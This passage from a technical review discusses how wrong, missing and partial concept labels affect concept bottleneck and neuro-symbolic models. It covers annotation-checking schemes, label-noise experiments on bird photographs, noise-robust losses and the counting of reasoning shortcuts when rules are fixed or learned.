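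The labels on 4 and 9 in the task with even and odd digits form such a set. The sums allow a network to read 4 as any digit from 4 to 9, so five of the nine possible wrong labels for a 4 are silent. One of these is 9, the most natural mistake. A correct label on a 6 would expose this mistake, because reading 4 as 9 forces the network to read 6 as 1.

The puzzle allows a similar check if the last symbol is also labelled, which was redundant when all labels were assumed correct. If the first symbol has the wrong label 3 and the last has the correct label 3, they add up to 6, which is not the required sum. The extra label doesn't catch errors in the middle pair, where the wrong label 2 on the second symbol still fits. With labels on all four symbols, any single error makes one of the sums wrong. Someone then has to recheck both labels in that sum, because either could be the wrong one.

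### The price of protection

Now suppose that each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and that the three wrong values are equally likely. Such a rate is realistic. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found wrong labels on 12% of the animal images in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection.

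With one annotator per symbol, the labels for two symbols are both right with a probability of $0.9^2 = 81\%$. If three annotators label each symbol and the majority decides, each label is right with a probability of $0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 97.2\%$, and both are right about 94.5% of the time. This requires three times as many annotations.

Checking the labels against the rules takes less work. Exactly one of two labels is wrong 18% of the time, and a third of these errors are silent. Both are wrong 1% of the time, and five of the nine wrong combinations are silent. In total, 6.6% of label pairs contain a silent error and 12.4% a detectable one. If annotators start again whenever they find a contradiction, the pair they accept is correct 92.5% of the time.

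| Plan | Average number of labels | Accepted labels all right |
|---|---|---|
| Two symbols, no check | 2 | 81% |
| Two symbols, repeated after a contradiction | 2.3 | 92.5% |
| Two symbols, majority of three labels each | 6 | 94.5% |
| Four symbols, repeated after a contradiction | 6.1 | 99.7% |

Labelling all four symbols and checking the sums takes about as much effort as the majority vote but leaves far fewer errors. An error then goes unnoticed only if a second error in the same pair restores the sum.

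The check on two symbols depends on the assumption that all meanings differ. If symbols can share a meaning, every pair of labels on the first and second symbols fits some solution, so the check can't detect wrong labels. Labels on all four symbols would still be useful, because they must make every sum correct.

### Errors that everyone makes

Majority voting works because independent annotators seldom make the same mistake on the same item. It doesn't help if they all follow the same misleading instruction, such as to mark a pedestrian only when the pedestrian is the reason to stop, because they will all omit the same pedestrians. If everyone mislabels the same 5% of symbols, adding annotators can't raise the chance that two labels are both right above $0.95^2 = 90.25\%$.

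Checking the labels against the rules may not reveal such an error either. Suppose an annotation form has the buttons for 0 and 3 swapped. Careful annotators who label all four symbols will record (3, 1, 2, 0), and both sums will still be correct. Swapping the columns for "red light" and "pedestrian" in the simplified car example would also go undetected. To find the mistake, a designer needs information that breaks the symmetry, such as an additional example in which the first two symbols add up to 1, or labels collected with a different form.

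Two sources of concept labels with the same average error rate can also differ greatly in their effects. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, generated images of robots whose body parts serve as concepts, then let a simulated expert and a language model correct a network's concept predictions. Both were right about 80% of the time. The expert's mistakes were spread evenly over the concepts, and its corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have. The language model's corrections achieved only 11%, because its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers for knees alone, the language model's corrections achieved the larger improvement and the expert's the smaller. These corrections were made after training, but wrong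 training labels can be concentrated in the same way.

*Federated learning*, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data, can be used to test the effect of conflicting definitions. In *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026), some organisations used reversed labels for some concepts. Answer accuracy hardly changed when 30% of organisations reversed the labels for 30% of concepts, but it fell noticeably when both shares were 60%. A majority vote would produce roughly the same pattern. Because both shares rose together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

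### Flipped labels on bird photographs

Most controlled studies of wrong concept labels use concept bottleneck models, which usually learn the step from concepts to answers. These models normally need a label for every concept in every training image, so errors are hard to avoid. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed the ten data sets most often used for these models and found noisy annotations in six. Penaloza and colleagues add that training itself creates errors. Training often includes random cropping, which can cut off a bird's tail that the label still describes.

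In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, to measure the damage from wrong labels. They used 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the bird has blue upperparts, and flipped each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability. Corrupting only the concept labels did almost as much harm as corrupting both these and the species labels.

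In their main experiments, they trained the concept extractor and the answer layer separately. Without added noise, this model got 96.5% of the concepts and 74.3% of the species right. They also trained both parts jointly, as neuro-symbolic researchers usually do. The table gives accuracies in per cent:

| Labels flipped | Separate training: concepts | Species | Joint training: concepts | Species |
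|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.8 | 57.7 | 85.9 | 75.2 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 50.3 | 78.4 | 69.2 |
| 30% | 89.1 | 23.3 | 67.6 | 59.8 |
| 40% | 85.4 | 4.0 | 57.3 | 50.1 |

With separate training, species accuracy falls sharply even though the concept score still looks reasonable. Joint training preserves species accuracy much better but makes the concept predictions worse, and at 40% noise they are only slightly better than random guessing.

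The pattern was similar but weaker on AwA2, a collection of animal photographs with 50 species and 85 concepts. With separate training and 40% noise, concept accuracy fell from 78.5% to 75.3% and species accuracy from 86.5% to 41.9%.

Park and colleagues also tried less random errors on CUB. In one version, flipping a concept's label also flipped the label of the next concept in the list. In another, the errors stayed within groups of related concepts, such as wing colours. At high noise levels, both versions lowered concept accuracy slightly more than random errors did, but the pattern was much the same. Foundation models are another source of noise. ChatGPT's concept labels for CUB agreed with the human ones only 21.8% of the time.

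### Why a few concepts suffer most

The average concept score doesn't show that the errors are concentrated in a minority of concepts. For each species, Park and colleagues call a concept *susceptible* if noise lowers its accuracy by more than the average over all 112 concepts. About 23% of concepts are susceptible. At 40% noise, the extractor got 39.6% of the susceptible concepts right, compared with 98.6% of the others. Some concepts will always lose more than the average, but that alone doesn't explain such a wide gap. Similar concepts were also susceptible when the researchers repeated the experiment with different random flips.

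Rarity probably explains much of the gap. Suppose 5% of images show a feature and annotators flip 10% of the labels. The label "present" is then correct on 4.5% of all images and wrong on 9.5%, so about two thirds of the "present" labels are false. At 40% noise, 93% of them are false. "Absent" labels remain reliable, because nearly all images lack the feature. A network trained on such labels may stop predicting the feature, even for the species that have it, which would explain an accuracy below 50%. The same could happen with the many rare concepts in BDD-OIA.

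The answer often depends most on these concepts. For 189 of the 200 species, all five concepts with the largest weights in the answer layer were susceptible.

### Two ways to train on noisy labels

Park and colleagues recommend *sharpness-aware minimisation*. At every training step, this method moves the network's weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Training therefore settles on weights where small changes barely increase the loss, which makes the network less likely to fit individual wrong labels.

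The gains were modest. At 20% noise, concept accuracy on CUB rose from 91.6% to 92.5% and species accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2%. At 40% noise, species accuracy was still only 5%. The method also improved species accuracy by 4.7 points without any added noise, so much of its benefit is largely unrelated to wrong labels. However, it beat two standard methods for noisy labels on concept accuracy, by about six points at 20% noise and eight at 30%.

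Penaloza and colleagues change the concept loss instead. Their *Concept Preference Optimization* adapts a technique for training language models on human preferences. It treats a label as better than the network's current guess, but not necessarily as correct:

1. The network predicts a probability for each concept.
2. The method draws a value at random from that prediction.
3. If the value matches the label, nothing changes.
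4. If it differs, the method applies the ordinary concept loss.

Let $p$ be the probability the network gives to the labelled value. The ordinary loss pushes the prediction towards the label with a strength of $1-p$. The new method does so only when the drawn value differs from the label, which happens with probability $1-p$, so its average strength is $(1-p)^2$.

The paper proves that wrong labels distort the gradient of its loss less than that of the ordinary loss. This can't fully explain why the method works, since halving the ordinary loss would also halve the distortion. And if the network confidently rejects a wrong label, with $p = 0.1$, the strength falls only from 0.9 to 0.81.

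A short calculation shows what the method does change. Suppose annotators flip a share $\gamma$ of the labels at random, and let $q$ be the probability that the network gives to the true value. The pushes in the two directions balance when

$$(1-\gamma)(1-q)^2 = \gamma q^2.$$

For $\gamma = 10\%$, this gives $q = 75\%$, whereas the ordinary loss gives 90%. Both methods favour the true value, but the new one leaves the network less certain, which may stop it from fitting wrong labels too closely when data is limited.

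In one of the paper's experiments, the errors stayed within groups of related concepts. The concept score below is AUC, the percentage of cases in which the network gives a higher probability to a random image that has the concept than to one that doesn't. Guessing scores 50. All models were trained jointly on CUB:

| Groups corrupted | Ordinary loss: species accuracy | Concept AUC | Preference loss: species accuracy | Concept AUC |
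|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 93.7 | 80.0 | 95.2 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 91.4 | 79.6 | 94.1 |
| 20% | 71.9 | 85.1 | 79.3 | 89.3 |
| 40% | 68.2 | 65.2 | 78.0 | 69.5 |

The method protects the answers far better than the concepts. At 40% noise, species accuracy is only two points lower than without noise, but the concept score has fallen by almost 26 points. Part of the gain in species accuracy is again independent of noise, since the method is already nearly five points ahead when there is none.

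A more realistic test used the certainty ratings that CUB's annotators gave with their labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels with the highest rating and up to 40% of those with the lowest. The preference loss raised the concept score from 87.6 to 91.3 and species accuracy from 73.3% to 79.3%.

### Correcting the errors afterwards

People can also correct a trained model's concept predictions. At 20% noise, Park and colleagues corrected the ten concepts with the highest entropy in each test image, which raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0%. Correcting ten random concepts raised it only to 62.1%. At 40% noise, accuracy was only 10.7% even when the corrected concepts were selected by entropy. This method requires someone to examine every new image. Selecting concepts by entropy also requires the network to be uncertain where it is wrong, and networks that have learned a shortcut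 are often confident in their errors.

Even with all 112 concepts corrected, models trained with 40% label noise reached only 53.1% accuracy, compared with 99.8% for models trained on clean labels, because the answer layer had also learned from the wrong labels.

*Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) edits the model itself, using *influence functions* to estimate how a trained model would differ if some of its training data had been different. This can help only after someone has found the label errors.

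### Missing labels do less harm than wrong ones

*Federated Concept-Based Models* compares missing and wrong labels directly. One of its tasks, ASIA, is a simulated diagnosis of lung disease with a handful of concepts. These are the results for a model that represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single probability:

| Concept labels in training | Answer accuracy | Concept accuracy |
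|---|---|---|
| All correct | 81.3% | 91.0% |
| 90% missing | 81.0% | 89.2% |
| 30% wrong | 81.7% | 88.6% |
| 60% wrong | 81.3% | 16.1% |
| 90% wrong | 72.5% | 15.5% |

Having 30% of the labels wrong is about as harmful here as having 90% of them missing. This may be because a yes-or-no label that is wrong with probability $\gamma$ carries at most $1 - H(\gamma)$ bits of information, where $H(\gamma)$ is the entropy of the error. At 30%, the limit is 0.12 bits, so about eight such labels carry as much information as one reliable label. At 10%, the limit is 0.53 bits.

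A wrong yes-or-no label is the opposite of the true one, so when 60% of the labels are wrong, the network learns the concepts in reverse. The model in the table then gets nearly every concept wrong but still answers as accurately as before. Its answer layer may have learned the reversed meanings, or it may have used other information in the lists of numbers. In a second architecture, answer accuracy fell from 81.0% to 64.1%.

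High answer accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model tolerates noise. *CI-CBM* (2026), for example, describes its model as robust because adding random noise to the concept scores used in training reduced accuracy only marginally. That result doesn't show whether the concepts kept their meaning.

### What carries over to fixed rules

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* treats neuro-symbolic predictors as concept bottleneck models with fixed rules. Both kinds of model can use the same concept loss, so wrong labels should harm their concept extractors in similar ways, especially for rare concepts. The theory of shortcuts does not cover this case, since Proposition 5 of Marconato and colleagues assumes correct labels.

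Random label errors do not always change which concept map fits the labels best. Suppose annotators label a yes-or-no concept on several images and a shortcut gets that concept wrong on all of them. The shortcut then matches a label only where the annotator made a mistake, so it fits more labels than the intended map only if most of the labels are wrong. With a 10% error rate, the probability of this is 10% for one label, 2.8% for three and 0.9% for five. The concept loss therefore works like a majority vote, as long as the network treats all images of a concept alike. A flexible network might memorise the wrong labels instead.

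The fixed rules can't adapt to reversed concepts as a learned answer layer can, so some labelling errors will show up as wrong answers or as a conflict between the two losses, though errors that follow a symmetry of the rules won't. If the rules are right, correcting every concept by hand always gives the right answer, so the ceiling of 53.1% that Park and colleagues found would not apply.

Some fixed rules, however, are very sensitive to single mistakes. A Sudoku board is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are valid. If a network misjudges each of them independently 1% of the time, it makes at least one mistake on 24% of boards. At 3%, the figure is 56%. Skirzyński and colleagues observed a similar effect: when blurrier images made their networks only a few percentage points less accurate on each condition, the share of boards with at least one mistake rose from a quarter to more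 than half.

Sharpness-aware training and the preference loss could both be combined with fixed rules, but neither uses the rules to find wrong labels. No published experiment seems to train a model with fixed rules on concept labels corrupted at a known rate and then check which shortcuts it learns. Experiments on BDD-OIA come closest, but nobody knows how many of the dataset's labels are wrong.

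The task with even and odd digits would suit such an experiment. Researchers could label 9s correctly and give every 4 they label the same wrong label, 9 in some runs and 2 in others. Reading 4 as 9 is consistent with all the sums, so a network that fits those labels should add perfectly while misreading all five even digits. No reading that gets every sum right treats 4 as 2, so a network given that label would have to get some sums wrong or ignore its labels.

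## When the rules are learned too: how far concept labels go

A model that learns its own rules can adjust them so that wrong concepts still give right answers, whereas a fixed rule would turn those concepts into wrong answers. Concept bottleneck models learn their rules, as do some neuro-symbolic models for tasks whose rules nobody can write down in advance. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* extends the theory of reasoning shortcuts to these models. It describes a model as a pair $(\alpha, \beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the concept map and $\beta$ is the learned rule. The correct rule is $\beta^*$.

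### Swapped concepts and a rule to match

The ambulance from the first section, which must stop only for pedestrians, goes wrong if its extractor swaps pedestrians and red lights. If the model also learns the rule, it can learn to stop for a "red light". Since "red light" now means a pedestrian, every action is correct. The table shows this model and a second one that is also always correct:

| True scene | Correct action | Swapped concepts | Tangled concepts |
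|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | none | none |
| Red light only | go | "pedestrian" | both |
| Pedestrian only | stop | "red light" | "pedestrian" |
| Both | stop | both | "red light" |
| Learned rule | | stop if "red light" | stop if exactly one concept is on |

Bortolotti and colleagues accept the swapped model. They say that a model has the *intended semantics* if

$$\alpha = \psi \circ P_\pi \quad\text{and}\quad \beta = \beta^* \circ P_\pi^{-1} \circ \psi^{-1},$$

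where $P_\pi$ reorders the concepts and $\psi$ renames the values of each concept separately. Each output then corresponds to one true concept, and the rule undoes the changes before it applies the correct logic.

A *joint reasoning shortcut* is any other pair that reaches the best possible task loss. The tangled model is one, because its "pedestrian" output depends on both the pedestrian and the light, and no renaming can separate them. A model with perfect concepts also counts if its rule is wrong for combinations that never occurred in training.

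This standard is more lenient than the one for fixed rules. In two-bit parity with a shared extractor, flipping both bits was a shortcut under fixed rules, but here it only renames the concepts, and the task has no joint shortcuts.

### How many joint shortcuts there are

The number of joint shortcuts with definite outputs is

$$\sum_{(\alpha,\beta)} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the support}\} - C,$$

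where $C$ is the number of pairs with the intended semantics. The formula resembles the count for fixed rules, but the sum now covers every possible rule as well as every map.

For the ambulance, two scenes lead to "stop" and two to "go". With the rule fixed, each scene can map to either of two combinations, which gives $2^4 = 16$ maps and 15 shortcuts. A learned rule may assign "stop" to any $m$ of the four combinations. The two stop scenes must map to those $m$ combinations and the two go scenes to the other $4-m$, so each rule allows $m^2(4-m)^2$ maps. The four rules with $m=1$, the six with $m=2$ and the four with $m=3$ give $36 + 96 + 36 = 168$ pairs of a rule and a map. Eight of these pairs have the intended semantics, since there are two orders of the concepts and two ways to name the values of each. The other 160 are joint shortcuts.

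Bortolotti and colleagues estimated the numbers for a task called MNIST-SumParity, in which the model judges whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd:

| Digits in use | Shortcuts, fixed rule | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused parts of the rule | All joint shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63 | about 127 | about 111,000 |
| 8 | about 262,000 | about 4.2 million | about $5.4 \times 10^{20}$ |

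(The paper describes the first column as the largest digit, but a direct count matches its figures only if it is the number of digits.)

Most of the increase comes from rules that differ only on concept combinations the network never outputs. Those differences don't affect the model's own answers, but they matter if a person corrects a concept by hand and so gives the rule a combination that never occurred in training.

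### When removing the definite shortcuts is enough

As with fixed rules, a network can also spread its probability over several concept combinations. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if a task has no definite joint shortcuts, every model with the best possible task loss has the intended semantics. The proof needs the two usual assumptions, that the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the answer, and a new one called *extremality*.

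Extremality is a condition on the layer that computes the answer. When the network splits its probability between two concept combinations with different answers, this layer must be less confident than it would be for the more clear-cut of the two. A layer that averages, like DeepProbLog's, meets this condition. For example, an even split between a "stop" combination and a "go" combination gives each action a probability of one half. The linear layer of an ordinary concept bottleneck model meets it only if its weights strongly favour one answer for each combination.

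Adding two digits has no joint shortcuts if one network reads both digits and training includes every pair. The network can't give two different digits the same output, because adding 0 to each gives different sums.

### Naming the concepts after training

Even then, which output stands for which digit is arbitrary. In one of the paper's trained models, output 0 stood for the digit 4, so the learned table gave $0+0=8$. Someone who knows addition could use that table to match every output to its digit, but they could also have given the model the addition rule from the start. Without that knowledge, one labelled image for each of nine digits is enough, and the tenth follows by elimination.

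Yes-or-no concepts can need even fewer images. Suppose a model has learned 21 of them perfectly, but in an unknown order and with some of them inverted. One densely annotated image doesn't reveal which output belongs to which concept. Five more images allow $2^5 = 32$ patterns of change from the first, enough for each concept to have its own. Six well-chosen images would be enough to identify all 21 concepts, if images with the required combinations exist.

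Naming outputs after training stops working when the network has merged concepts. To judge whether a sum is odd, a network only needs one output for all even digits and another for all odd ones. Labels collected afterwards can show that an output means "even", but they can't recover the difference between a 2 and a 4, so the network has to be retrained with the labels. Without retraining, the best possible naming gets two of the ten digits right, for an accuracy of 20% and a concept F1 of about 7. Two of the tested models that learned their rules scored almost exactly that, with accuracies of 20% and 22% and an F1 of 7.

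Bortolotti and colleagues use the test-set annotations to match outputs to concepts before they compute any score. Their concept scores therefore fall only when concepts are merged or tangled, not when they are misnamed.

### What the models learned without labels

They trained a concept bottleneck model on four tasks with task labels only. Clevr consists of computer-generated scenes with two to four objects, which the model sorts into three classes. The rule score measures the answers that the learned rule gives when it receives the true concepts, after matching. All scores are F1, averaged over five runs:

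| Task | Answers | Concepts | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Parity of the sum | 90 | 9 | 54 |
| Clevr | 99 | 19 | 1 |
| BDD-OIA | 62 | 43 | 42 |

The first row is consistent with the theorem, although the model also had a small entropy term. Without that term, the concept score for sums fell to 74 and the rule score to 37, while the answer score stayed at 98. DeepProbLog, which had the correct rule, reached a concept score of 43 on parity and 25 on Clevr. Having the rule helped considerably on parity but was far from enough on either task.

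### Adding concept labels

On parity, the researchers then increased the number of labelled digits from none to all ten, two at a time. They trained the network on the concept labels first and on both kinds of label afterwards, because it had difficulty learning both at once. More concept labels improved the concepts and the rule. Entropy and reconstruction terms did not improve either further. *Contrastive learning*, which trains the network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image and different outputs for different images, reduced merging but also did not further improve the concepts or the rule.

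A harder version of the task shows the limits of concept labels. The training data contains no pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second, and the test on new data uses only those pairs. Some models also received *rule examples*, which give the answer layer the true digits and the correct answer without any image:

| Concept labels | Rule examples | Answers, familiar pairs | Rule, familiar pairs | Answers, new pairs | Rule, new pairs |
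|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 99 | 55 | 1 | 47 |
| None | all | 99 | 56 | 1 | 58 |
| All | none | 97 | 88 | 40 | 31 |
| All | all | 97 | 95 | 97 | 69 |

Full concept labels were not enough to recover the right rule. They raised the score for answers on new pairs from 1 to 40, and it reached 97 only when rule examples were added. Rule examples alone did not improve the score on new pairs, because a correct rule is of little use if the network treats different digits as the same.

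Concept labels fall short because they fix $\alpha$ but put no condition on $\beta$. The missing pairs correspond to 25 entries in the rule's table, each of which can be "odd" or "even". So $2^{25}$ rules, or about 34 million, fit all the training data even when the concepts are perfect.

The final rule score of 69 is hard to interpret because its standard deviation over five runs is 27 points. Some runs may have recovered the rule completely while others did not.

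Partial labels can even make the learned rule worse. On the sum task, labels for 20% of the digit pairs left the concept score at 99, but the rule score fell from 100 to 67. The same layer still scored 98 when it used the network's own concept probabilities, so it must have relied on details of those probabilities other than which digit was most likely.

### Swapping parts between models

Researchers call it *leakage* when the concept outputs carry extra information for the answer layer. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, test for it by combining the concept detector of one trained model with the answer layer of another. If both models use the concepts in the same way, the swap should barely reduce performance.

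Five models learned concepts and species jointly from the CUB bird photographs, with all 112 concepts labelled. Species accuracy was 70.7% with the original pairings and 70.2% after swapping. The detectors' outputs matched 95.7% of the concept labels.

This is good evidence that full labels give independently trained models a common vocabulary, but weaker evidence that the models detect the named features. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) points out that the usual concept labels are majority votes for each species, so all images of a species have identical labels. A detector could recognise the species and output its standard list of features, even when the photograph hides the bird's legs, and swapping would not reveal this.

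Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez did not test weaker supervision on the birds. They used drawings of coloured shapes with ten yes-or-no concepts and five classes, kept every label, and lowered the weight of the concept loss:

| Weight | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, swapped pairs | Agreement with concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

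Lowering the weight is different from using fewer labels, although both had the same effect in the calculation for even and odd digits. The swap test is also stricter than the equivalence that Bortolotti and colleagues accept, because two models with perfectly separated concepts would fail it if they ordered those concepts differently. Matching the outputs before swapping would show how much of the collapse comes from renaming and how much from tangled or merged concepts.

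As a remedy, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez train one detector with five answer layers at once and hide a random fifth of the concepts from each layer, so an encoding that suits only one layer brings little benefit. At a weight of 0.1, this raised swapped accuracy from 26.1% to 48.6%. Agreement with the labels rose only to 62.3%. A detector that always output "absent" would match 60% of the labels, because every drawing has exactly four of the ten concepts.

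### Compared with fixed rules

The digit tasks allow a direct comparison of the labels needed in theory. One network reads both digits, and a label here gives the meaning of one digit in every image:

| Task | Labels, fixed rule | Labels, learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, all pairs in training | 0 | 0 to separate the digits, 9 to name them |
| Parity of the sum, all pairs | 10 | 10 |
| Parity, one kind of pair missing | 10 | 10, plus the answers for 25 pairs |

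Parity needs all ten labels whether the rule is given or learned, because the model can always mistake an unlabelled digit for another of the same parity and still get the right answer. Learning the rule adds two problems. First, the task no longer determines which name belongs to which concept, though a few labels can fix this if the concepts are well separated. Second, the training data must include the correct answer for every combination of concepts, or someone must supply the missing answers. More concept labels on the same images can't replace those answers.

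Bortolotti and colleagues note that rule examples require no extra labelling where an image already has both concept and task labels. For the missing pairs, someone has to know the right answer, and with many concepts there are too many pairs to fill in. On Clevr, Bortolotti and colleagues supplied up to 500 randomly chosen combinations, and the learned rule still did not generalise to others. Training on several tasks that share concepts also restricts the possible maps, but according to Marconato and colleagues, neither this nor concept labels remove all joint shortcuts.

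Choosing the labels is also harder, because the solver that Takemura and colleagues use for this would have to consider every possible rule as well as every assignment of concepts.
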